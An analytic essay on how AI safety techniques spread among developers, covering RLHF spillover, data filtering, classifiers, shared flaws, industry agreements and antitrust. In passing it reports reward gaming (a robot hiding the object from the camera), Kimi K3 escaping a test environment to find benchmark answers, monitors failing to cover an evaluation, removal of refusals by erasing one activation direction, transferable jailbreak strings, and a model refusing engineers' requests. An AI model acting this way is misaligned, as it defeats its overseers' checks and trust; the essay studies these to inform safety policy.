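An AI developer can share a safety technique by publishing it, without letting inspectors into its laboratory. Publishing is inexpensive and makes the technique available to every rival at once, but the developer cannot choose who uses it or for what. The most widely adopted method of alignment (getting a model to do what people intend) spread this way. It trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour, and it made models safer in some respects and much easier to sell.

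### Training a model on human judgements

Paul Christiano and colleagues at the competing developers OpenAI and DeepMind set out the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their motive was safety. Reinforcement learning normally needs a formula that rewards good behaviour, and a capable system may exploit any gap between the formula and what people want. For many tasks, nobody can write a good formula, but people can recognise good behaviour.

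In their method, a person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If it gives the clips scores of r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A is

e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))).

If the reward model scores one clip a point higher than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring clip is 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The system then trains against the reward model instead of the person, so it needs little human time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

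The weakness is that the system learns to get the judge's approval, which it can do without completing the task. In one OpenAI experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

### The small model that people preferred to GPT-3

In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, so it might answer a question with more questions. Ouyang and colleagues changed this in three steps:

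1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of requests, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. The model gave several answers to each request, contractors ranked them, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model practised giving answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced in step 1.

The penalty matters because the reward model only roughly approximates the contractors' judgement. Without the penalty, the model being trained could find strange answers that score well but that no person would like.

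Raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of untuned GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred the tuned one about 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning for the largest tuned model used less than 2% of the computation used in GPT-3's original training.

This is the standard example of capability spillover because a method that began as safety research made models more useful to customers than making them a hundred times larger did. It mainly made the models more marketable. The tuned models gained little new knowledge and did slightly worse on some standard tests, but people could now use the knowledge already in them.

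The safety results were mixed. The tuned models invented facts less often than GPT-3 and, when asked to be respectful, produced about 25% fewer toxic answers. But when asked for toxic text, they produced more of it than GPT-3 did, because they were better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

Rivals adopted the method quickly. Anthropic described an assistant trained with human feedback in April 2022, DeepMind described one in September, and in July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, an open-weight model tuned on more than a million human comparisons. Knowledge of the method also spread as researchers changed employers. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2017 paper, had left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic, and they took their tacit knowledge with them.

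OpenAI initially kept its lead after publishing. The 2022 paper appeared about eight months before ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in much the same way, and no rival launched a comparable product in those months. But ChatGPT's success drew money and competitors into the field, so a faster race among all developers may have been a greater harm than any loss of OpenAI's lead.

Christiano defends the research in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argues that researchers needed a simple working method before they could study harder problems, such as how to supervise a system whose work people cannot judge. He also thinks others would soon have developed the method anyway, so its effect on the speed of AI progress was small. Finally, he argues that holding it back would have led people to underestimate what models could do, making progress more abrupt once they found out.

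The claim that others would have developed the technique anyway is plausible, since Google had already trained a model to follow instructions by imitation alone in 2021. But any developer that shares a technique can make the same claim, and nobody can test it. The argument about abrupt progress depends on how people would have used the extra time. A slower start would have helped only if safety research had continued at the same pace without the attention and money that ChatGPT brought.

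Ouyang and colleagues offer a different defence. They argue that developers will not adopt an alignment method that makes models worse or costs a lot, so a cheap method that improves the product is more likely to spread. On this view, rivals adopted the technique only because it also improved their products.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

A developer sharing a safety technique would like to know its spillover before publishing it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked the related question of whether models that do well on safety tests are simply the more capable ones. They combined 26 chat models' results on a range of ordinary tests, such as mathematics and reading, into a single capability score that captured about 71% of the differences between the models. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test.

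A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative correlation means the more capable models tend to be less safe. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%.

| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82% |
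| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers people like (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Winning users' votes against another model (Chatbot Arena) | 62% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's refusals | −28% to −43% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or hacking | −81% to −88% |

About half of the safety tests mostly measured capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, get higher scores on these tests and advertise the result as progress on safety, the practice that gives the paper its title. More capable models were also better at recognising moral considerations, but they did no better on a test of ethical behaviour in text adventures.

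Ren and colleagues conclude that aligning models with human preferences is hardly distinct from making them more capable, since people prefer smarter assistants. In the 2022 experiment, however, raters preferred the much smaller model. Both results can be explained if human feedback gives a model a large improvement only once. After all models have had that improvement, as most of the chat models Ren and colleagues compared had, people's preferences among them depend mainly on capability.

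The correlations are also only an indirect guide to spillover, because they compare different models, whereas a donor needs to know how a technique changes a given model. A method that halved a model's false statements and changed nothing else would have no spillover, even though TruthfulQA scores would still correlate with capability across the models on the market. The direct test is to train the same model with and without the technique and compare the two versions' safety and abilities.

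Even so, the negative correlations are useful because they identify safety problems that developers can't fix by making models more capable and that therefore need separate work. A later case supports the finding about hacking. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI gave its Kimi model more training in 2026, the model's ability to exploit security flaws rose steadily along with its other skills.

### A ranking of techniques by spillover

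The ranking below is partly a judgement, because the evidence for each kind of technique comes from different tests.

| Technique | Capability spillover | What the recipient gains besides safety |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods such as human feedback | High | A more useful product |
| Evaluations | Low to high | A target for improving its models |
| Misuse classifiers | Low | The confidence to release a stronger model |
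| Incident reports | Very low | Warning of weaknesses in its own systems |
| Data filtering | None or negative | Little, and it loses a skill |

Evaluations vary the most. A test of resistance to jailbreaks does little for a model's other abilities, but a test of truthfulness measures something every customer wants. A hard hacking test is riskier to share, since a developer can use it to train a model to hack. Misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests and answers, work outside the model, so they don't make it more capable. A recipient that feels safer with them may still develop AI faster, as the models of AI races suggest. Incident reports mostly help recipients avoid known failures, though detailed ones can also help attackers.

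A developer loses the least by sharing safety techniques that do little to make models more capable, but rivals also have the least reason to adopt them. Companies didn't need to be persuaded to train models with human feedback, because customers rewarded every company that did. A company that filters its training data gives up some of its model's ability and gets little commercial benefit in return.

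*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes another way such practices can spread, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods, and its new hires tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. Amodei reports that other companies almost always become more interested after hearing this a few times. The evidence is one chief executive's account of the company's own influence. The mechanism also works only on developers that compete for the same staff, which may leave out those with the weakest safety. Amodei admits that a company has more influence when it leads the field, but that leading also speeds the field up.

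### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Data filtering removes dangerous material before a model can learn from it. It is especially relevant to open-weight models, because anyone can alter them and their developers can't recall them. Developers usually teach a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that people can consistently undo the existing protections on open-weight models within a few hundred steps of further training.

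O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They filtered the training data so that the models would lack knowledge related to biological weapons. A simple program searched each document for suspicious terms and cleared about 92% of the documents. A small language model then screened the rest to select which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. In a stricter version, they skipped the second check and removed every document the search had flagged.

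The filtered models did far worse on questions about dangerous biology, and no better than chance on one form of the test. Filtering did not measurably reduce their other abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about the subject. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier protections.

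Circuit breaking, one of those earlier protections, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly failed when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a company could accidentally destroy the safeguard while adapting a model to its own work. The filtered models still lacked the harmful knowledge after the same training.

However, when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well. An agent that can search the web could find such a passage itself. Circuit breaking helped against this, so the two methods complement each other, but no defense the researchers tested withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. They also tried teaching models false information about biological weapons and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Publishing that result could save other developers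 from repeating the experiment.

The models were small, and the tests measured knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon, so the results may not apply to frontier models. However, the project shared its method unusually fully. O'Brien and colleagues released their code, data and models, whereas the companies that had mentioned filtering their own data by then had not explained exactly what they removed or how well it worked. The method also came from a nonprofit and a government body, which had no product to protect.

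### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot used a form of data filtering on a frontier-scale model in October 2026. Its previous model, Kimi K3, had worried governments. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and its American counterpart, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from doing offensive hacking. In August, K3 escaped from a test environment to look up the answers to a benchmark online.

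According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the growing hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to security material in the general data for the middle stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

It then measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program's source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

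| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts reversed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The difference is even smaller for an attacker who needs only one working exploit. With two flaws to try, and assuming the attempts succeed independently, the attacker's chance of getting a working exploit falls from 99% to 96%.

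Filtering probably worked less well here than in the biology experiment for two reasons. First, Moonshot AI started filtering late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with further training, and K3 could already hack. Second, hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Removing facts about a virus need not make a model worse at programming, but removing its ability to understand software would ruin it as a coding assistant.

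The released model still scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, which suggests that a developer can filter its data and remain competitive. No public evidence connects Moonshot's decision to the work of O'Brien and colleagues, and companies had been filtering data before either of them. The case therefore shows that a rival can adopt this kind of technique, but not that publication caused it to do so.

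Moonshot said it did not want open weights to advance the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Independent tests broadly support Moonshot's claim about the model's lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 93 days behind the best closed models in general performance on 3 December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's model of June 2026 on three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one.

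For potential victims, the absolute level of safety matters more than how developers rank. Anthropic can monitor Claude Mythos 5 users and block them, but about five months after its release anyone could download a model with comparable hacking skills. Anthropic's safeguards therefore delayed unrestricted access to these skills, and how long they did so depended on its rivals.

Moonshot faced the same problem. An attacker can choose whichever open model hacks best, so protection depends on the least restricted one. By Moonshot's figures, its cuts lowered the best score available to an attacker only from 90.5% to 85.7%, DeepSeek's score, and about half of the benefit was lost. If DeepSeek had made a similar cut, both efforts would have been more effective.

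### Free classifiers and testing tools

Developers also give away finished safety tools. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a small open-weight model that labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. OpenAI followed in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, which can apply a policy the user writes. These tools mainly suit companies that build products on other people's models and cannot afford to train their own classifier.

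Testing tools have spread among more experienced users. AISI released Inspect, a framework for running evaluations, in 2024, and the research organisation METR moved its tests to it. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, in which one AI model simulates users and tools while another judges how the tested model behaves. Anthropic tried it on 14 models, including some from rivals, and AISI used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Shared tests make companies' results easier to compare, which can reduce the uncertainty about rivals that undermined cooperation in the laboratory experiments. But once a test is public, a developer can train its model to pass without making it safer in other situations.

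Neither kind of tool protects against someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model they run themselves. A classifier is a separate program, so that person can leave it out. Refusals trained into the model take a little more work to remove. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that 13 open chat models each relied on one main pattern of internal activity to refuse requests. Erasing this pattern made the models comply with harmful requests and barely affected their other abilities. People now share copies of popular models with the refusals already removed.

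Filtering is the hardest of these protections to undo, because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. Even so, one attack on the filtered biology models took only about 17 hours on two chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 400 times as many parameters, so the same attack on it would need far more computing power, which would deter an amateur but probably not a government.

Free classifiers therefore help most when a company controls access to its model and lacks only the money or expertise to protect it. They help much less when a company releases the model's weights, and not at all when a company leaves the classifiers off, as OpenAI did with its monitors before the attack on Hugging Face.

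### When everyone has the same flaw

When rivals successfully adopt an alignment method, several developers can be exposed to the same hidden flaw. The table compares this shared failure with separate failures among five developers. In the first two rows, each developer has a 1% risk of failing in a given year.

| Source of risk | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 1% each | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
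| One shared flaw with a 1% chance of causing failure | 1% | 1% |
| A shared flaw (0.2%) plus independent risks of 0.2% each | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The first two rows have the same average number of failures, one developer every 20 years, but the failures are spread differently. Independent risks are worse if a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, because there are five separate chances of one. In this pure weakest-link case, it is better for everyone to use the same method. A shared flaw becomes worse once five failures at once would do more than five times the harm of one, for example if the world can survive one failure but not five.

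Developers and their customers rely on one another's systems in an emergency. For example, when Anthropic's model refused to help Hugging Face's engineers, they could turn to a Chinese model, but they would have had no alternative if every model had refused in the same way.

The third row is closer to a real transfer, because a good method lowers each developer's risk as well as linking the risks. Each developer's own risk falls from 1% to about 0.4%, and the chance of any failure falls by three-quarters, but the chance that all five fail rises from almost nothing to 1 in 500. This tradeoff is clearly good if one failure would be a disaster in itself, but bad if one failure could be contained and five could not.

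Some evidence suggests that real models share only some of their flaws. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues developed strings of odd-looking text that made open models answer harmful requests, then tried the same strings on commercial models. The strings worked on 66% of requests to Google's PaLM 2 but only 2% of requests to Anthropic's Claude 2. Both companies were trying to train their models to refuse such requests, so models trained with the same aim and similar methods can still have different weaknesses.

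Recipients can keep some of this variety by adapting a shared method with their own data and adding a different second defence, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they combined filtering with circuit breaking. This matters most for free classifiers, because an attacker can download one, practise against it in private until an attack works, and then use that attack on every company that runs an unmodified copy.

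One advantage of a shared method is that a single report of a flaw can warn every developer that uses it. Companies that host their models can repair them for all their customers at once. People who have downloaded an open-weight model have to install the repair themselves, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw can keep the old copy.

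## Safety agreements among American AI companies

Publishing a safety technique makes it available to attackers as well as rivals. This hardly matters for a training method, but matters a great deal for a new way around a model's refusals. Since 2023, American AI companies have set up several arrangements to exchange such information privately, test one another's models and agree on common standards. All of them are voluntary, and each leaves out some developers whose models could cause serious harm.

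| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they share or promise | What holds them to it | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Warnings about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | A voluntary agreement | xAI, Chinese developers |
| Joint testing, summer 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Access to released models, and test results | Nothing after the exercise | All other developers |
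| Safety talks, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Plans for common standards | Nothing | Meta, xAI, smaller companies |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | The same three as founders | Rules for tests, incident reports and auditors | Undecided | Meta and many open-source developers at first |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | A "morally binding" promise | Amazon, Microsoft, Chinese developers |

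### Private warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six companies had agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities in their models, threats to those models, and new capabilities that could cause serious harm.

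A company gives up little by sending such warnings. Another company that hears of a new jailbreak can repair its own model without learning how the sender trains models. The sender gives up more by reporting a dangerous capability, because competitors learn what is possible and may avoid some failed experiments, much as French weapons designers avoided testing bad designs because of American hints.

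It is hard to judge how well the agreement works. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very few details of how members exchange information are public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often members send warnings or whether recipients act on them.

A quick warning could have helped in the summer of 2026. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic had reported four by the end of September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). If the first company to notice the problem had told the others at once, they might have checked their own tests sooner. But Hugging Face was not one of the Forum's six members, so a warning inside the Forum might never have reached the company that most needed it.

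### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies switched off some of the filters around their models so that the tests would measure the models themselves.

The results, which both companies published that August, showed different weaknesses in each company's models. On questions that tend to make models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined much less often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests.

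A second company's tests can catch flaws that the first company's tests miss. If each company's tests miss a given flaw 30% of the time, and the misses are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the companies train and test their models in similar ways.

Neither company revealed much, because each could already buy access to the other's models. Using models that were already on sale also limited what the exercise could find. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so testing released models would not have prevented it. To find such problems, a company has to let outsiders see how it trains and tests its models, which is much more sensitive than sharing access to released ones.

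Neither company was obliged to continue. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests, but that access depended on a competitor's goodwill.

### A standards body without a government behind it

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google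 on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

The three companies first wanted federal oversight of the new body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by late September they had decided to go ahead without it. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

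李's Chinese account of the plan, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the draft order's failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more.

Under the plan, the Standards Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, certify independent auditors and spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have made. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The group was considering Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, for a leading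 post and Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback, as a scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached everyone it was considering.

The planned Standards Authority would be weaker than FINRA, to which it has been compared. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises its work. The Authority's founders have not said how it would enforce its rules. Unlike INPO, the nuclear operators' inspection body, it would have no regulator backing it, so a company that failed an audit might ignore the result.

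The founders also expect to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of evaluations. The Authority could cover them later if it judged their models capable enough. This is too narrow for safety, since some of the excluded developers release models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Smaller companies, by contrast, worry that their largest competitors will write rules that they later have to follow. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

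One way to meet both objections would be to give outside developers and independent experts a vote on the standards before applying them to everyone. This would slow agreement, and companies with weak safeguards might use their votes to keep the standards low, as oil companies did through the American Petroleum Institute.

### What six companies promised at the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name uses Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

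- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

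The internal checks address the weakness behind the July attack, since a team assigned to find unmonitored activities might have noticed that OpenAI's monitors did not cover the evaluation.

The accord creates no legal duty, though its text leaves open the possibility of turning the promises into law later. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and promised to name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about 10 people. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic calling the accord only "a start" and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks saying the companies are "accepting responsibility" for safety.

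The accord covers Meta and xAI, which took no part in planning the Standards Authority. But its promises are vague enough that a company could satisfy a demand for "robust internal controls" with either a good monitoring system or a poor one. In the laboratory experiments, pledges worked well when everyone knew how much effort was enough and poorly when they did not. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If they adopted the Standards Authority's rules, the six companies would have a definite level to aim for.

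### Safeguards that a rival's carelessness can lower

A careless developer usually endangers others through its own models. It can also do so by giving careful developers a reason to relax. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined the safety policies that 13 organisations had published by October 2025. At least six judged the risk of their own models partly by comparison with other models. The clearest clauses were these:

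| Company and date of policy | When it might lower its safeguards | Limits it set itself |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | It would press for American regulation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer's model has high or critical capability without comparable safeguards | It would announce the change, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk and stay more protective than the other developer |
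| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security have similar capabilities | The clause concerned security levels |

The policies of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were less explicit. They focused on the danger a model adds to what is already available, which could include competitors' models.

Anthropic's clause had become broader over time. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Its October 2024 policy dropped the emergency requirement. In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind removed a sentence that made its adoption of some safety measures depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

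Varian's model predicts that a careful person will make no more effort than a careless one, and these clauses write that behavior into company policy. Anthropic and OpenAI justified the clauses by saying that their own safeguards would reduce total risk very little if an equally capable model lacked similar ones. This is true for some kinds of misuse, because an attacker can choose the least protected model.

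The argument fails for harms that grow with the number of users. Suppose a careless developer has 5% of 100 million users and causes four serious accidents per million users, while the careful developers cause one per million. The total is 115 accidents. If the careful developers lower their safeguards to match, the total rises to 400. Williams and colleagues cite bad health advice and damage to users' mental health as examples of such harms. They add that people can combine models with different strengths to do something that no single model would allow.

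A company using the clause also has to judge whether its rival's model is as capable as its own, whether it is less protected, and what the effect on total risk would be. Companies struggle to measure even their own models' abilities, and competitors may keep some safeguards secret. If a company gets each judgement right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all three right about half the time.

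Under a clause of this kind, two developers can also use each other as an excuse. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, for example, could each have pointed to the other's model as a reason not to limit its own model's hacking skills. Safeguards can also weaken gradually. If each of ten releases is 5% more dangerous than the best available comparison, and then becomes the comparison for the next, the risk rises by 63% in total.

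The case for the clauses is that companies may abandon strict promises under competition. A company that could never adjust its safeguards might lose customers to a careless rival, or refuse to make a promise at all. OpenAI's conditions reduce the danger of the clauses, since a public announcement lets others challenge its judgement. Companies could reduce it further by asking an outside evaluator to confirm the comparison before they relax their safeguards. They could also promise to strengthen their safeguards whenever a competitor does.

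### When safety cooperation becomes a cartel

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably limit competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing how much the agreement harms competition against how much it helps.

Felstead lists seven ways AI developers could work together on safety, from testing each other's models to sharing computing power and agreeing to pause development. The main legal worries are that developers could limit output, fix prices, divide markets or exchange commercially sensitive information. The risk levels below are rough judgements based on those worries, not legal rulings.

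| What competitors do together | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report flaws and safety incidents | Low | Each company still decides what to sell and when |
| Test each other's released models | Low | The tests reveal few commercial secrets |
| Share methods for making models safer | Low to medium | Some methods also reveal product plans |
| Set safety standards | Medium | Large companies could use them to shut out small ones |
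| Share launch dates or details of unreleased models | High | Competitors could coordinate their products |
| Agree to slow down or pause | Highest | The agreement limits what companies produce |

This helps explain why two company leaders seem to disagree about the law. Lehane, talking about safety cooperation in general, said that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google. Amodei, writing the same week about controlling the pace of development, said that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

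An agreement to slow down AI development may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept an engineering society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding prevented low bids from leading to unsafe buildings. An agreement to pause AI development has the same problem, because its safety benefit comes from reducing competition. Testing a rival's model makes it safer without reducing competition.

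Companies that fear a lawsuit may cooperate less, even when cooperation is lawful. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators which kinds of safety cooperation they would allow. Later that year, the regulators withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, in force since 2000.

Felstead proposes clearer guidance and new laws modelled on existing rules for sharing information and doing joint research. Under one of these rules, companies that register a joint research project pay limited damages if they lose an antitrust case. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower protection that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. As Claims Journal describes it, the bill would cover exchanges of information, so it would do little to protect companies that wanted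 to slow down together.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) asked antitrust experts to debate how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a special exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought any explicit coordination would require some form of exemption or guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the contributors, so their views may not represent the profession.

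Antitrust guidance is probably enough for incident reports, joint tests and open standards. For a slowdown, though, the safest legal route is for the government to set the pace by law, because companies would then be obeying a rule instead of agreeing among themselves. Antitrust law generally allows companies to lobby for such a rule together.

### Amodei's plan and who it favours

In essays from September and November 2026, Amodei argues that developers should keep building AI but slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study these behaviors. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

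The plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts who would have nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Their checks would cover the internal work that the 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic left out. Anthropic committed to the idea in September and has since begun working with such evaluators.

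Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter for this too, because a company will hesitate to slow down unless someone can confirm that its competitors are doing the same.

By November, Amodei was asking for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a general limit on the pace of frontier AI, and speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei still expects companies to copy one another's published safety methods, but they have less reason to copy a slowdown, because a company that slows down may lose customers and staff.

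In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects that the company in front should not decide how fast everyone moves. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already follows many of the practices it wants the government to require. An equal slowdown would also prolong any lead Anthropic has. If it is three months ahead of a competitor and both halve their speed, the competitor needs six months to reach the point where Anthropic is now.

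Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Banks have supervisors working inside them because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Without that threat, Karpf expects evaluators to end up like the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. Pay makes the problem worse, because an evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for a job there.

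The investigation of the July attack partly answers this. METR, which Amodei names as a possible evaluator, investigated the attack with Redwood Research and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. But OpenAI had already admitted responsibility and invited the investigators in. An evaluator that discovered a secret problem would face much more pressure to stay quiet.

Karpf wrote before Amodei proposed, in his November essay, that embedded evaluators be required by law. Such a law could address several of the objections by having a public body choose the evaluators, pay them from a fee on every developer and bar them from joining a company they had recently inspected. It would not settle who writes the rules. Karpf wants the government to write them without letting the industry shape them, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could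 already enforce existing law more aggressively. Regulators would still need technical help, and many of the people who can give it work for the companies.

### What Anthropic's delay achieves

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

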